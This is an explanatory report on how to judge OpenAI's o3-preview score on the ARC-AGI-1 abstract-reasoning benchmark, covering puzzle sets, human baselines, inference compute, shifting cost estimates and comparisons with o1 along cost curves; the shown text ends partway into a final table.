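# OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI: judging a capability jump when inference compute differs

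## The benchmark and the scores before o3

ARC-AGI-1 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles on small coloured grids. The computer scientist François Chollet published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, has run competitions on it and tested commercial AI models against it. For five years language models did badly on these puzzles. On 20 December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did very well, using far more computation per puzzle than the models people compared it with.

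How large an advance o3 made depends on how one accounts for the computation it used. Earlier systems might also have achieved part of the gain with a larger budget, even though the scores alone look like a break with everything before o3. To separate the effect of the budget from the rest of the gain, one needs to know what those systems scored, on which puzzles, by what method and at what price.

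ARC-AGI-1 has since become much less useful for ranking the best models. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether high-scoring models have grasped the rules behind the puzzles, describes the benchmark as near saturation, meaning that leading models now score close to the maximum. The o3 result can now be judged against almost two years of later scores.

### A puzzle worked through

Each puzzle, called a "task", gives the solver a few pairs of input and output grids. One rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets one more input and has to produce its output.

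ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a very simple example on grids of two cells by two. In the first pair, the input has a blue cell in the top left corner and three blank cells, and the output is blue all over. In the second, the input has a yellow cell at the bottom left and the output is all yellow. The third pair repeats this with a pink cell, again at the bottom left. The test input has a red cell at the bottom right. The answer is a grid of four red cells. (The underlying file holds only integers, so the choice of colours is arbitrary.)

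A solver could get even this toy puzzle wrong. In all three examples the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour found on the left" fits them as well as the intended rule does. That rule fails on the test input, where the left-hand column is blank. The solver has to guess from only three examples which features matter.

Real puzzles are larger. According to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, a puzzle has 3.3 example pairs on average, and its grids can measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The rules include completing a symmetrical pattern, counting objects, and extending a line until it rebounds off an obstacle. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand and made each one different so that a solver could not get far by recalling a similar one. Solving them requires no language and no knowledge of the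 world beyond what he took to be close to innate in humans, such as the notions of objects, number and simple geometry.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, which he distinguished from how much skill it already has. His formal definition of intelligence reduces, schematically, to the expected value of a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

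Priors are the relevant information built into the system at the start, experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning, and generalization difficulty measures how much the test situations differ from what came before. The ratio does not include computation. Chollet discussed computational efficiency, along with efficiency in time, energy and risk, as something others might add to the definition later. He also wrote that nobody should be able to "buy" performance on a good benchmark with unlimited training data. The formula has no similar safeguard against raising a score with more computation when answering, and the dispute over o3 is largely about this omission.

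### Scoring, puzzle sets and human scores

An answer earns credit only if the output grid has the right dimensions and the right colour in every cell. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, gives the current limit as two. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, which is why a score on 100 puzzles can be 75.7% rather than a whole number.

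ARC Prize's overview page, *ARC-AGI-1*, lists four sets of puzzles: 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private puzzles and 100 private ones. The organisers use the private set to decide the competitions, in which entrants submit a program that runs offline on the organisers' machines. Commercial models cannot take part because using them requires sending the puzzles to the company's servers. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, explains that the organisers did not want the private puzzles to reach companies that might train on them. In mid-2024 they introduced the semi-private set and a separate leaderboard for testing commercial models.

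The sets differ in difficulty, so a score on one is not directly comparable to a score on another. When ARC Prize tested five commercial models in September 2024, all five scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower on the semi-private set than on the public evaluation set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 21% to 14%. The semi-private puzzles may be harder, or the public ones may have been in the models' training data, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which. ARC Prize made equal difficulty across the evaluation sets a design goal only with the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-2.

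If we treat the 100 semi-private puzzles as a random sample from a larger pool, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Two systems that score a few points apart may therefore be equally good, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of 20 or 40 points.

Human scores vary with the people and the puzzles. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved all of them. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested a far broader group of 1,729 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. On average, they solved 47.8% of the public evaluation puzzles at the first attempt, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. On the easier training set, they solved 76.2% within three attempts. Vahdati and colleagues cite this study for a score of 77% on the public evaluation set, but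 that is close to the training-set figure and well above the evaluation figure LeGris and colleagues report. For 790 of the 800 public puzzles, at least one participant found the solution.

"Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean anything from about 60% to nearly 100%. Estimates of how long people need also vary. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, whereas LeGris and colleagues measured 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the training set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the evaluation set. Their participants had to build the answer cell by cell in a web interface and also describe the rule in words, which may explain some of the difference.

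### Tokens, samples and inference compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model's network. The computation used for an answer, called inference compute or test-time compute, therefore grows with the number of tokens. The price does too, since companies charge for their models by the token.

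Inference compute is separate from the computation used in training, which the developer does once, before anyone uses the model. Mitchell illustrates the difference with older systems. A network that recognises handwritten characters needs a lot of training but then classifies a new character almost instantly. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training in this sense but did an enormous search at every move. Models like OpenAI's o1 and o3 need a lot of computation both in training and at inference.

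A model can use more computation on a puzzle in several ways. It can write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. It can also make many complete attempts, called samples, from which some procedure picks one answer. As Mitchell understands the o3 test, OpenAI gave the model the same question many times and submitted the most common answer.

Another method for ARC puzzles is to have the model write computer programs instead of answer grids. Software runs each program on the example inputs and discards it if it fails to reproduce the example outputs. An answer grid the model proposes directly can't be checked this way, because nobody outside ARC Prize has the correct answer. Generating hundreds of programs is therefore worthwhile even if most are wrong, as long as a few good ones pass. A program can still pass every example and get the test grid wrong,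 as the left-hand-column rule would.

A single score described models fairly well when they answered with little or no intermediate reasoning. This changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which were trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize argued that a system with variable inference compute has no single objective score, since any score depends on how much compute the tester allowed. OpenAI had fixed that amount for o1-preview and had not disclosed it. ARC Prize concluded that comparisons between such systems have to include efficiency as well as accuracy.

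The finished version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, had low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and its score on ARC-AGI-1 depended on the setting. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that o1 scored 20.5% at the low setting with an average of 7,000 tokens per puzzle, 31% at medium with 13,000, and 35% at high with 22,000. The costs were $0.43, $0.79 and $1.31 per puzzle, or roughly $60 per million tokens in each case.

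OpenAI had published a chart showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each doubling of compute added the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of the same size required more compute than the last. ARC Prize noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found the same pattern on ARC-AGI-1 with an older model, by varying how many programs the model wrote for each puzzle.

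### Scores before 20 December 2024

The table below gives the main results from before o3-preview, the later name for the tested version of o3. It lists no cost for most systems because ARC Prize did not require costs until the o3 test.

| Date | System | Method | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language model alone | Not stated | 0% | Not reported |
| 2020 | Winner of the first Kaggle competition | Brute-force program search | Private | About 20% | Not reported |
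| By early 2024 | Best competition entries | Various | Private | About 35% | Not reported |
| June 2024 | Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | Thousands of programs per puzzle, tested on the examples | Public evaluation | 42% | Not reported |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | Language model alone | Semi-private | 4.5% | Not reported |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | Language model alone | Semi-private | 5% | Not reported |
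| September 2024 | o1-mini | Chain of thought | Semi-private | 9.5% | Not reported |
| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Language model alone | Semi-private | 14% | Not reported |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Chain of thought | Semi-private | 18% | Not reported |
| 2024 competition | ARChitects | Test-time training | Private | 53.5% | Not reported |
| 2024 competition | MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% | Not reported |
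| December 2024 | MIT and Cornell team | Test-time training and synthetic puzzles | Semi-private | 47.5% | Not reported |
| December 2024 | Jeremy Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 500 programs per puzzle, improved in rounds | Semi-private | 53.6% | Not reported |
| December 2024 | o1, low | Chain of thought | Semi-private | 20.5% | $0.43 |
| December 2024 | o1, medium | Chain of thought | Semi-private | 31% | $0.79 |
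| December 2024 | o1, high | Chain of thought | Semi-private | 35% | $1.31 |
| December 2024 | Ensemble of Kaggle entries | Many low-compute solvers combined | Private | 81% | Not reported |

(The date for o1 is that of the model's release; ARC Prize published the token counts and costs on 29 January 2025.)

Language models on their own made little progress. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, solving only about five puzzles. Developers had greatly increased the size of their models and training data over those four years.

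Programs without a language model did better for much of that time. The first competition, held in 2020 on the data-science platform Kaggle, drew 913 teams. According to the foundation, the winner wrote a library of basic grid operations by hand and had a computer try combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. This solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and similar solvers dominated for the next three years. By early 2024 the best competition entries had reached about 35%, according to Mitchell.

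Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that worked. LeGris and colleagues report that he scored 42% on the public evaluation set with about 8,000 programs per puzzle, using a majority vote to choose among the remaining programs' answers. ARC Prize reports 43% with 2,048 programs and does not name the set, so the two accounts probably refer to different runs. By either account, generating thousands of programs and filtering out the failures raised GPT-4o's score to above 40%, from 9% on the public evaluation set by itself.

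Berman's result supports the same point with a cleaner comparison. *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024), published two days before the o3 announcement, describes his method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a batch of programs, software scored them on the examples, and the best ones became the starting point for the next batch, up to 500 programs per puzzle. The model scored 14% on the semi-private set without this procedure and 53.6% with it. Both scores come from the same 100 puzzles and the same model, so the 40-point difference comes from the extra computation and the search procedure that directed it. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

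The competition entries instead used small language models and a technique called test-time training, in which the solver briefly retrains the model on altered copies of a puzzle's examples before answering it. Vahdati and colleagues record 55.5% for the team MindsAI and 53.5% for the ARChitects, whose system was the best open-source entry. The rules gave each program at most 12 hours for the whole private set, or a little over 7 minutes per puzzle. The team from MIT and Cornell also used test-time training, and improved its system by training it on 400,000 artificially generated ARC puzzles. Mitchell found these results surprising and a little disappointing. Chollet had thought a solver should need hardly any training in the domain, only a few examples per puzzle and ideally little computation, but the 2024 winners did well without meeting any of these conditions.

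In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the post that announced the o3 result, ARC Prize mentions that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle solutions could score 81% on the private set. It does not say how the ensemble chose its answers. If a puzzle counted as solved whenever any entry had solved it, then 81% is a ceiling that no real submission with two attempts per puzzle could count on reaching. The figure still shows that low-compute methods, taken together, could already solve most of the private puzzles, and ARC Prize cited it as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was saturating.

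Not all of these scores are directly comparable, because they come from different puzzle sets. MindsAI, the ARChitects, the ensemble and the 2020 Kaggle winner have scores on the private set. Greenblatt's 42% comes from public puzzles, and GPT-3's 0% from an unnamed set, presumably not the semi-private one, which did not exist in 2020. Only GPT-4o, the other commercial models, the versions of o1, Berman's system and the MIT and Cornell system have scores on the semi-private set, so these are the scores to compare with o3-preview's.

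ARC Prize tested o3-preview on the same set. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The first score is about 71 points above GPT-4o and 41 above o1 at its high setting, but only 22 above Berman's score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The size of the jump depends greatly on which predecessor is used for comparison, and the predecessors differed widely in how much computation they used on each puzzle.

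Chollet compared o3 with earlier language models. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) attributes to him and dates to the day of the announcement, he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and noted that progress from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 5% had taken four years. According to the announcement, no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to such scores. Greenblatt's experiment is relevant to this claim but doesn't refute it. Extra computation and a filter took GPT-4o a good part of the way, but each further gain then required multiplying the number of programs. ARC Prize had estimated in September that beating the benchmark by brute-force search would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

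In the same announcement, ARC Prize required every reported result to include efficiency, because systems' budgets for answering now varied so much. Whether "step-function increase" is still accurate once computation is counted depends on how much o3-preview used and what earlier systems could have scored for the same money.

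## How much inference o3-preview used and what it cost

OpenAI has never disclosed how much computation the o3-preview tests took, but ARC Prize published the number of samples, the number of tokens and the time per puzzle, which is enough to work out how the two runs differed. Its dollar figures are less reliable because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. ARC Prize instead priced the tokens as if they came from another model, and it has changed its choice of model twice.

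The results, with the costs as ARC Prize now lists them, are these:

| Test set | Run | Score | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle | Listed total cost | Listed cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | Low-compute | 75.7% | 6 | 33.5 million | 1.3 | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | High-compute | 87.5% | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 13.8 | $456,000 | $4,560 |
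| Public evaluation (400 puzzles) | Low-compute | 82.8% | 6 | 111 million | Not reported | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400 puzzles) | High-compute | 91.5% | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | Not reported | $760,000 | $1,900 |

ARC Prize's labels are easy to misread because they describe efficiency, so the low-compute run is listed as "high" and the high-compute run as "low". Most press reports call the high-compute run, with 1,024 samples, "o3 high".

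### Tokens per puzzle and per sample

On the semi-private set, the low-compute run used 335,000 tokens per puzzle and the high-compute run used 57 million. Dividing by the number of samples gives almost the same length for a single attempt in both runs:

$$\frac{33{,}500{,}000}{100 \times 6} \approx 55{,}800 \qquad\qquad \frac{5{,}700{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 1{,}024} \approx 55{,}700$$

In the high-compute run, the model therefore reasoned for about as long on each attempt but made about 171 times as many attempts. This explains the whole difference in computation, which ARC Prize gives as "roughly 172x". The 12-point gain from 75.7% to 87.5% came from drawing more samples and combining them. The settings on o1 instead made each answer longer.

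The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) calculated how long the text from the high-compute run would be in print. Each attempt would fill about 137 pages, and the 1,024 attempts at one puzzle would total about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it turned 1,024 attempts into one answer. Mitchell understood it to be a majority vote, whereas ARC Prize speculated that a second model evaluated the reasoning as it was produced. If so, the token count may or may not include that model's tokens. They can't have added a large fixed amount to the count for each puzzle, though, because tokens per sample would then have been visibly higher in the run with only six samples.

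The times are harder to interpret. The high-compute run took about 11 times as long per puzzle for 170 times as many tokens, so much of the extra work must have happened in parallel. But if all the samples for a puzzle ran side by side, each would have produced about 67 tokens per second in the high-compute run and more than 700 in the low-compute run, which is odd for the same model. The testers may have run several puzzles at once and divided the total time by the number of puzzles, or OpenAI may have given the two runs different hardware. ARC Prize does not explain how it measured the times.

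On the public set, the low-compute run used about 46,000 tokens per sample, but the high-compute run used only about 23,000. The low-compute figure is somewhat lower than on the semi-private set, which could be because the public puzzles are easier. The high-compute figure is harder to explain. At the low-compute rate, 1,024 samples on each of 400 puzzles would use 18.9 billion tokens, and ARC Prize lists 9.5 billion, almost exactly half. Either the run used fewer samples than stated, the count covers only part of the run, or the entry is wrong. The semi-private figures are more reliable because they are consistent with each other.

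### Three prices for the same tokens

Turning a token count into dollars requires a price basis, meaning a price per million tokens. ARC Prize has used three.

The original figures are still available in secondhand accounts. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives $2,012 for the low-compute run on the semi-private set, or $20 per puzzle, and an estimated $346,000 for the high-compute run, or $3,460 per puzzle. The low-compute figure works out to $60 per million tokens, the same rate as in ARC Prize's costs for o1. No price for o3 was available, so ARC Prize presumably used o1's.

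The high-compute cost was always less certain than the low-compute one. ARC Prize gave no cost for that run on the day of the announcement because, according to its note, which Willison quoted, OpenAI had not settled the pricing. It gave only the 172-fold ratio, and the $346,000 figure comes from multiplying $2,012 by 172. Willison did the same for the public set, where the low-compute run had cost $6,677, and got about $1.15 million. The figures of $3,000, $3,400 and $3,460 per puzzle in later reports are different roundings of the semi-private estimate, based on the same run and the same pricing.

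On 24 March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computation per answer and was then OpenAI's most expensive model. The cost of the low-compute run on the public set rose from $6,677 to $66,772, which implies a price of $600 per million tokens. At that price the semi-private runs cost about $200 per puzzle at low compute and $34,000 at high compute. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*, reported the change as from about $3,000 to about $30,000.

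According to Ord, ARC Prize had noticed that its cost estimate for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, the weaker model. Mike Knoop gave TechCrunch a slightly different reason, in a story republished by BusinessGhana. He thought o1-pro was a closer match to o3's true cost "due to amount of test-time compute used", but stressed that it was still a proxy.

Knoop's reasoning may count the sampling twice. The token count already reflects the amount of test-time compute, because it grows in proportion to the number of samples. OpenAI has not said how o1-pro works, but if it is expensive because OpenAI runs several hidden attempts for each answer it bills, then its price also includes repeated sampling. The o1-pro price would be right if an o3-preview token took about ten times as much computation as an o1 token, for instance because the model was much larger, but nobody outside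 OpenAI has evidence of that.

On 10 December 2025 ARC Prize changed the basis again, to $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI had released on 10 June 2025 (Artificial Analysis, *o3-pro*). ARC Prize had promised in March to update the costs once o3 had an official price, and the released o3 had been on sale since April. It did not say why it used o3-pro's price instead. A likely reason is that, according to OpenAI, the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview and did not offer the same level of test-time compute (ARC Prize, *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). Because o3-pro uses more compute than the released o3, ARC Prize may have considered it the closest model with a published price. The worry about counting the samples twice applies to this price as well.

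The following costs are for the semi-private set under each of the three price bases. The March 2025 totals are the token counts multiplied by $600 per million tokens.

| Price basis | Price per million tokens | Low-compute run | Per puzzle | High-compute run | Per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (o1's rate) | $60 | $2,012 | $20 | $346,000 | $3,460 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro) | $600 | $20,100 | $201 | $3.42 million | $34,200 |
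| December 2025 (o3-pro) | $80 | $2,680 | $27 | $456,000 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize missed one entry in its last update. The low-compute run on the public set is still listed at $66,772, which is based on o1-pro pricing, while the other three costs match the o3-pro price. At the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens cost $8,880, or about $22 per puzzle instead of the listed $167. The published figures therefore imply that a public puzzle cost six times as much as a semi-private one, even though it used about 17% fewer tokens.

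Mixing price bases has caused errors elsewhere too. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* correctly gives about $200 per puzzle for the low-compute run at o1-pro prices. It then multiplies by 172 for the high-compute run but reports $3,400, the old December figure, instead of $34,400.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize allows a system on its public leaderboard to spend at most $10,000 because, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, one could solve the benchmark by brute-force search with unlimited computation.

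The $10,000 limit must apply to a whole run, not to each task as Ord describes it. Under a per-task limit, the high-compute run would have qualified in December 2024, at $3,460 per puzzle, and stopped qualifying only when the price rose to $34,000. But ARC Prize ruled in the original announcement that only the low-compute run was within its budget, and the leaderboard note refers to systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". The high-compute run cost about 35 times the limit at the December 2024 price, 340 times at o1-pro's price and 46 times at o3-pro's.

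The low-compute run initially cost $2,012, well within the limit, and ARC Prize ranked it first on the leaderboard. ARC Prize's later estimate, based on o1-pro prices, was about $20,100, twice the limit. If ARC Prize had applied its rule to that estimate, it would have had to remove the entry.

ARC Prize removed only the high-compute run, which had appeared on its December chart. In a notice on the revised leaderboard, quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, it noted that o3 at high compute was missing and cited the $10,000 rule. The low-compute run stayed on the chart at $200 per puzzle, and a month later ARC Prize still described that run as having been eligible. Knoop said the foundation had kept the label "preview" on o3 to reflect uncertainty about its price, and on the leaderboard that label marks results as unofficial. Perhaps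 ARC Prize considered eligibility settled by the December price, but it did not say so.

At the o3-pro price, the low-compute run costs $2,680, which is within the $10,000 limit again. But if the limit covers the semi-private and public tests together, the total has gone from $8,689 in December 2024 to $11,560 now, which is over the limit, once the leftover public-set figure is corrected. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* keeps the $10,000 limit and a footnote that still refers to o1-pro pricing for an estimate on ARC-AGI-2.

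### What a person costs

o3-preview cost about $27 per puzzle. Published estimates of what it costs to pay a person to solve one range from $0.30 to $5.

The highest estimate of the human cost comes from ARC Prize, which gives roughly $5 per puzzle in its announcement and says it had paid people to solve them. It does not say how it arrived at the rate or whether it paid for failed attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay written before the repricing, Ord contrasts o3's $3,000 per puzzle with the $3 for which an untrained person would solve one. He gives no calculation, but he probably read the $3 figure from ARC Prize's chart, which he reproduces and which has a point for the average worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

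Vahdati and colleagues calculate $0.30 to $0.60 by assuming that a person needs one to two minutes and is paid the median wage, which works out to about $18 an hour. The result depends heavily on the assumed time. At the same wage, the 6 minutes 39 seconds that LeGris and colleagues measured per attempt on the public evaluation set would cost about $2.

The payments in that experiment offer another check. LeGris and colleagues paid each participant $10, plus a possible $1 bonus. In the evaluation half of the study, an average of 10.3 of the 948 participants completed each of the 400 puzzles, so each person did four to five on average. Before bonuses, that comes to about $2.30 per puzzle attempted. Participants solved 64.2% within three attempts, so each solved puzzle cost about $3.60. On the easier training set, the same calculation gives about $1.70 per puzzle attempted and $2.20 per puzzle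 solved.

These figures are based on what people accepted as payment for the work, including time spent on instructions and on puzzles they failed. $2 to $5 is therefore a better estimate than $0.30 to $0.60, which covers only the solving time of a fairly quick person. By that estimate, at the o3-pro price, the low-compute run cost 5 to 13 times as much as paying a person, and the high-compute run roughly 900 to 2,300 times as much. With the lowest human estimate, the high-compute run cost 15,000 times as much.

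### Tokens, time, operations or dollars

When ARC Prize began requiring cost figures, it called them only a starting point and said the industry would have to work out which metric best tracks efficiency. By April 2025 it was describing efficiency in terms of speed, cost and tokens together. These measures can differ widely. For example, the high-compute o3-preview run used 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute run but took only 11 times as long.

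The time a model takes to answer matters to users, but it is a poor measure of computation because a company can shorten it by running more of the samples in parallel or using faster chips, without reducing the amount of computation.

Tokens are a good measure when the model stays the same, as it did between the two o3-preview runs. They are less reliable for comparing different models, because a large model does more arithmetic for each token than a small one. The most direct measure of that arithmetic is the number of floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that the hardware carries out. A common approximation for a language model is

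$$C \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of the model's parameters that are active for each token, and $T$ the number of tokens. (It leaves out the extra work of attending to earlier text, which grows as an answer gets longer.) If o3-preview had 100 billion active parameters, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the low-compute run would have taken about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations per puzzle and the high-compute run about $10^{19}$. OpenAI has not disclosed the real number. For the ratio between the two runs this does not matter, since $N$ cancels out, but a comparison of o3-preview with o1 in operations is impossible without it. OpenAI has been similarly reticent elsewhere. Ord notes that its chart of o1's accuracy against computation had no numbers on the compute axis.

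The remaining measure is cost in dollars, which is available for almost any system one can buy and puts language models, program search and people on one scale. A price also reflects the size of the model to some extent, because a company that charged less per token than its computation cost would lose money on every answer. But it also includes the company's profit margin and its guess at what customers will pay. The listed cost of the o3-preview runs rose tenfold in March 2025 and fell by 87% in December, although the tests were long over and the computation had not changed. Ord pointed out in 2025 that prices four months after the test were not necessarily a good guide to what it had cost at the time. The o3-pro price came even later, six months after the test.

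Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for expressing the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. It concedes that human cost is not a fundamental quantity but argues that it corresponds to economic usefulness. This helps when comparing tasks of very different lengths, where a higher cost may only reflect a larger task. On a single set of puzzles, it doesn't change the comparison between two models, because both costs are divided by the same number.

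None of these measures includes training. Pfister and Jud criticise ARC-AGI for limiting the computation a system may use to find its answers while ignoring what went into training it. o3-preview's training included 75% of the public training puzzles, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much the training cost.

Dollars are the most practical unit for comparing o3-preview with o1, provided one also gives the price basis and the token counts. Each basis assumes a price for an o3-preview token relative to an o1 token. The December 2024 basis prices them equally, so comparing costs is the same as comparing token counts. At o3-pro's price, an o3-preview token costs a third more than an o1 token. At o1-pro's price, it costs ten times as much, which removes most of o3-preview's apparent lead over the o1 trend.

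## Comparing o3 with o1 at equal cost

At the latest prices, o3-preview scored 75.7% for about $27 per puzzle, while o1 scored 35% for $1.31. If o1 could also have scored 75.7% at $27 per puzzle, the larger budget would explain the whole 41-point gap. But ARC Prize never ran o1 at that cost, or o3-preview at o1's cost, so an equal-cost comparison requires extrapolating one model's results to a cost at which only the other was tested.

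### How to read a cost curve

A cost curve plots a system's score against its cost per puzzle. ARC Prize draws the cost axis on a logarithmic scale, so the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $10 to $100. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels and notes that these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

o1's three settings give a short curve. Between the low and high settings the cost rose from $0.43 to $1.31 and the score from 20.5% to 35%, which gives a slope of

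$$\frac{35 - 20.5}{\log_{10}(1.31/0.43)} \approx 30 \text{ points per tenfold increase in cost}$$

or about 9 points per doubling. This is a common slope. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), found that many of OpenAI's reasoning models climb ARC-AGI-1 at roughly the rate of 20% to 80% for 100 times the inference compute, which is also 30 points per tenfold.

A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. At o1's slope, getting from 35% to 65% would raise the cost from $1.31 to about $13 per puzzle, and another 30 points would raise it to $131. The line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flat at both ends.

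A new model that scores higher than o1 may be further along the same curve, in which case o1 would have reached the same score if someone had paid for more compute. Or the curve may have shifted to the left, so that the new model reaches every score for, say, a third of the cost. In the middle of the curve, where a tenfold increase in cost adds 30 points, a threefold shift adds about 14 points at equal cost. Near the top, where both curves are flat, it adds almost nothing. Ord therefore preferred to describe such improvements as a ratio of costs in his January 2025 essay for Forethought.

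The new model's curve may also be steeper, so that each tenfold increase in cost raises the score by more. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. This halves the exponent in the number of positions searched, so a search that would have examined a million positions examines about a thousand. Finally, the curve may level off at a higher ceiling, such as 80% instead of 40%. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher ceiling much more impressive than a shift to the left, because exponentially growing costs soon outgrow a constant-factor saving.

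These cases are hard to tell apart with only a few data points. One curve may look steeper than another only because its points are nearer its middle, and a curve that looks flat may be close to 100% or may have leveled off well below it.

### Ord's objection to the December chart

ARC Prize announced the o3-preview results with a chart of this kind, which also showed o1. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, most people took the chart to mean that o3 was much better than o1. He objected that the two models' cost ranges didn't overlap, so the chart couldn't be used to compare them at equal cost. Even at the original price of $20 per puzzle, the cheapest o3-preview run cost 15 times as much as the most expensive o1 run, a gap that doesn't look very wide on a logarithmic axis.

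Ord also asked whether o1 did any better than brute force, which here means running a model many times and keeping the best answer. For comparison, he used experiments from *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had several language models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On a set of real software bugs, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

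Coverage often rose in nearly a straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis. Ord pointed out that these curves looked much like OpenAI's chart for o1, especially between 20% and 80%. The shape of o1's curve was therefore little evidence that o1 did better than brute force. He guessed that it did, because OpenAI was unlikely to have spent so long developing it otherwise, but no one could tell from the published data how much better it was.

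In the same experiments, Brown and colleagues found that models of one family, such as the smaller and larger versions of Meta's Llama 3, had curves with similar slopes but different horizontal positions. A better model needed fewer attempts to reach a given coverage, by a roughly constant factor. If o1 and o3 are related in this way, o3's curve should be a shifted copy of o1's.

But high coverage helps only if someone can recognise a correct answer, and a model that outputs ARC grids directly has nothing to check them against. Brown and colleagues also tested performance without a checker on a set of mathematics problems. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the smaller Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best method of picking one answer, by majority vote or with a second model as judge, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote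 fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, even if many of its other answers are correct. If OpenAI chose o3-preview's answers by voting, the benefit of extra samples should have diminished quickly.

Ord drew tentative conclusions from the chart by putting a line through each group of points. He found that o1 was about three times cheaper than o1-preview and o1-mini at the same score, and that o3-preview also seemed better than o1 for its cost. He was unsure about o3-preview because o1's curve would have levelled off somewhere on the way to 76%, perhaps at a fairly low score. Another reason for doubt was that OpenAI had trained o3-preview, but not o1, on ARC puzzles. He considered the chart weak evidence overall, and added that OpenAI presumably had an internal version with both models tested over the same range of costs.

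### The verdict at each price

In March 2025, ARC Prize repriced o3-preview's low-compute run from $20 to $200 per puzzle, which moved its point to the right on the cost axis. On 2 April, Ord wrote that o3 was now "barely above the o1 trend", and that ARC tuning could easily explain the remaining gap. He was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model. He estimated that it used a thousand times less compute, and thought its results did break the trend. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 34.5% for o3-mini at its high setting, almost the same as o1's 35%, so o3-mini's advance over o1 was in cost.

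In December 2025 the price of the low-compute run fell back to about $27. How o3-preview compares with o1 at that price depends on how one extends o1's curve. The table shows the score o1 would have reached at each of the three prices under three extensions.

| Extension of o1's curve | At $20 (o1's price) | At $27 (o3-pro's price) | At $201 (o1-pro's price) |
|---|---|---|---|
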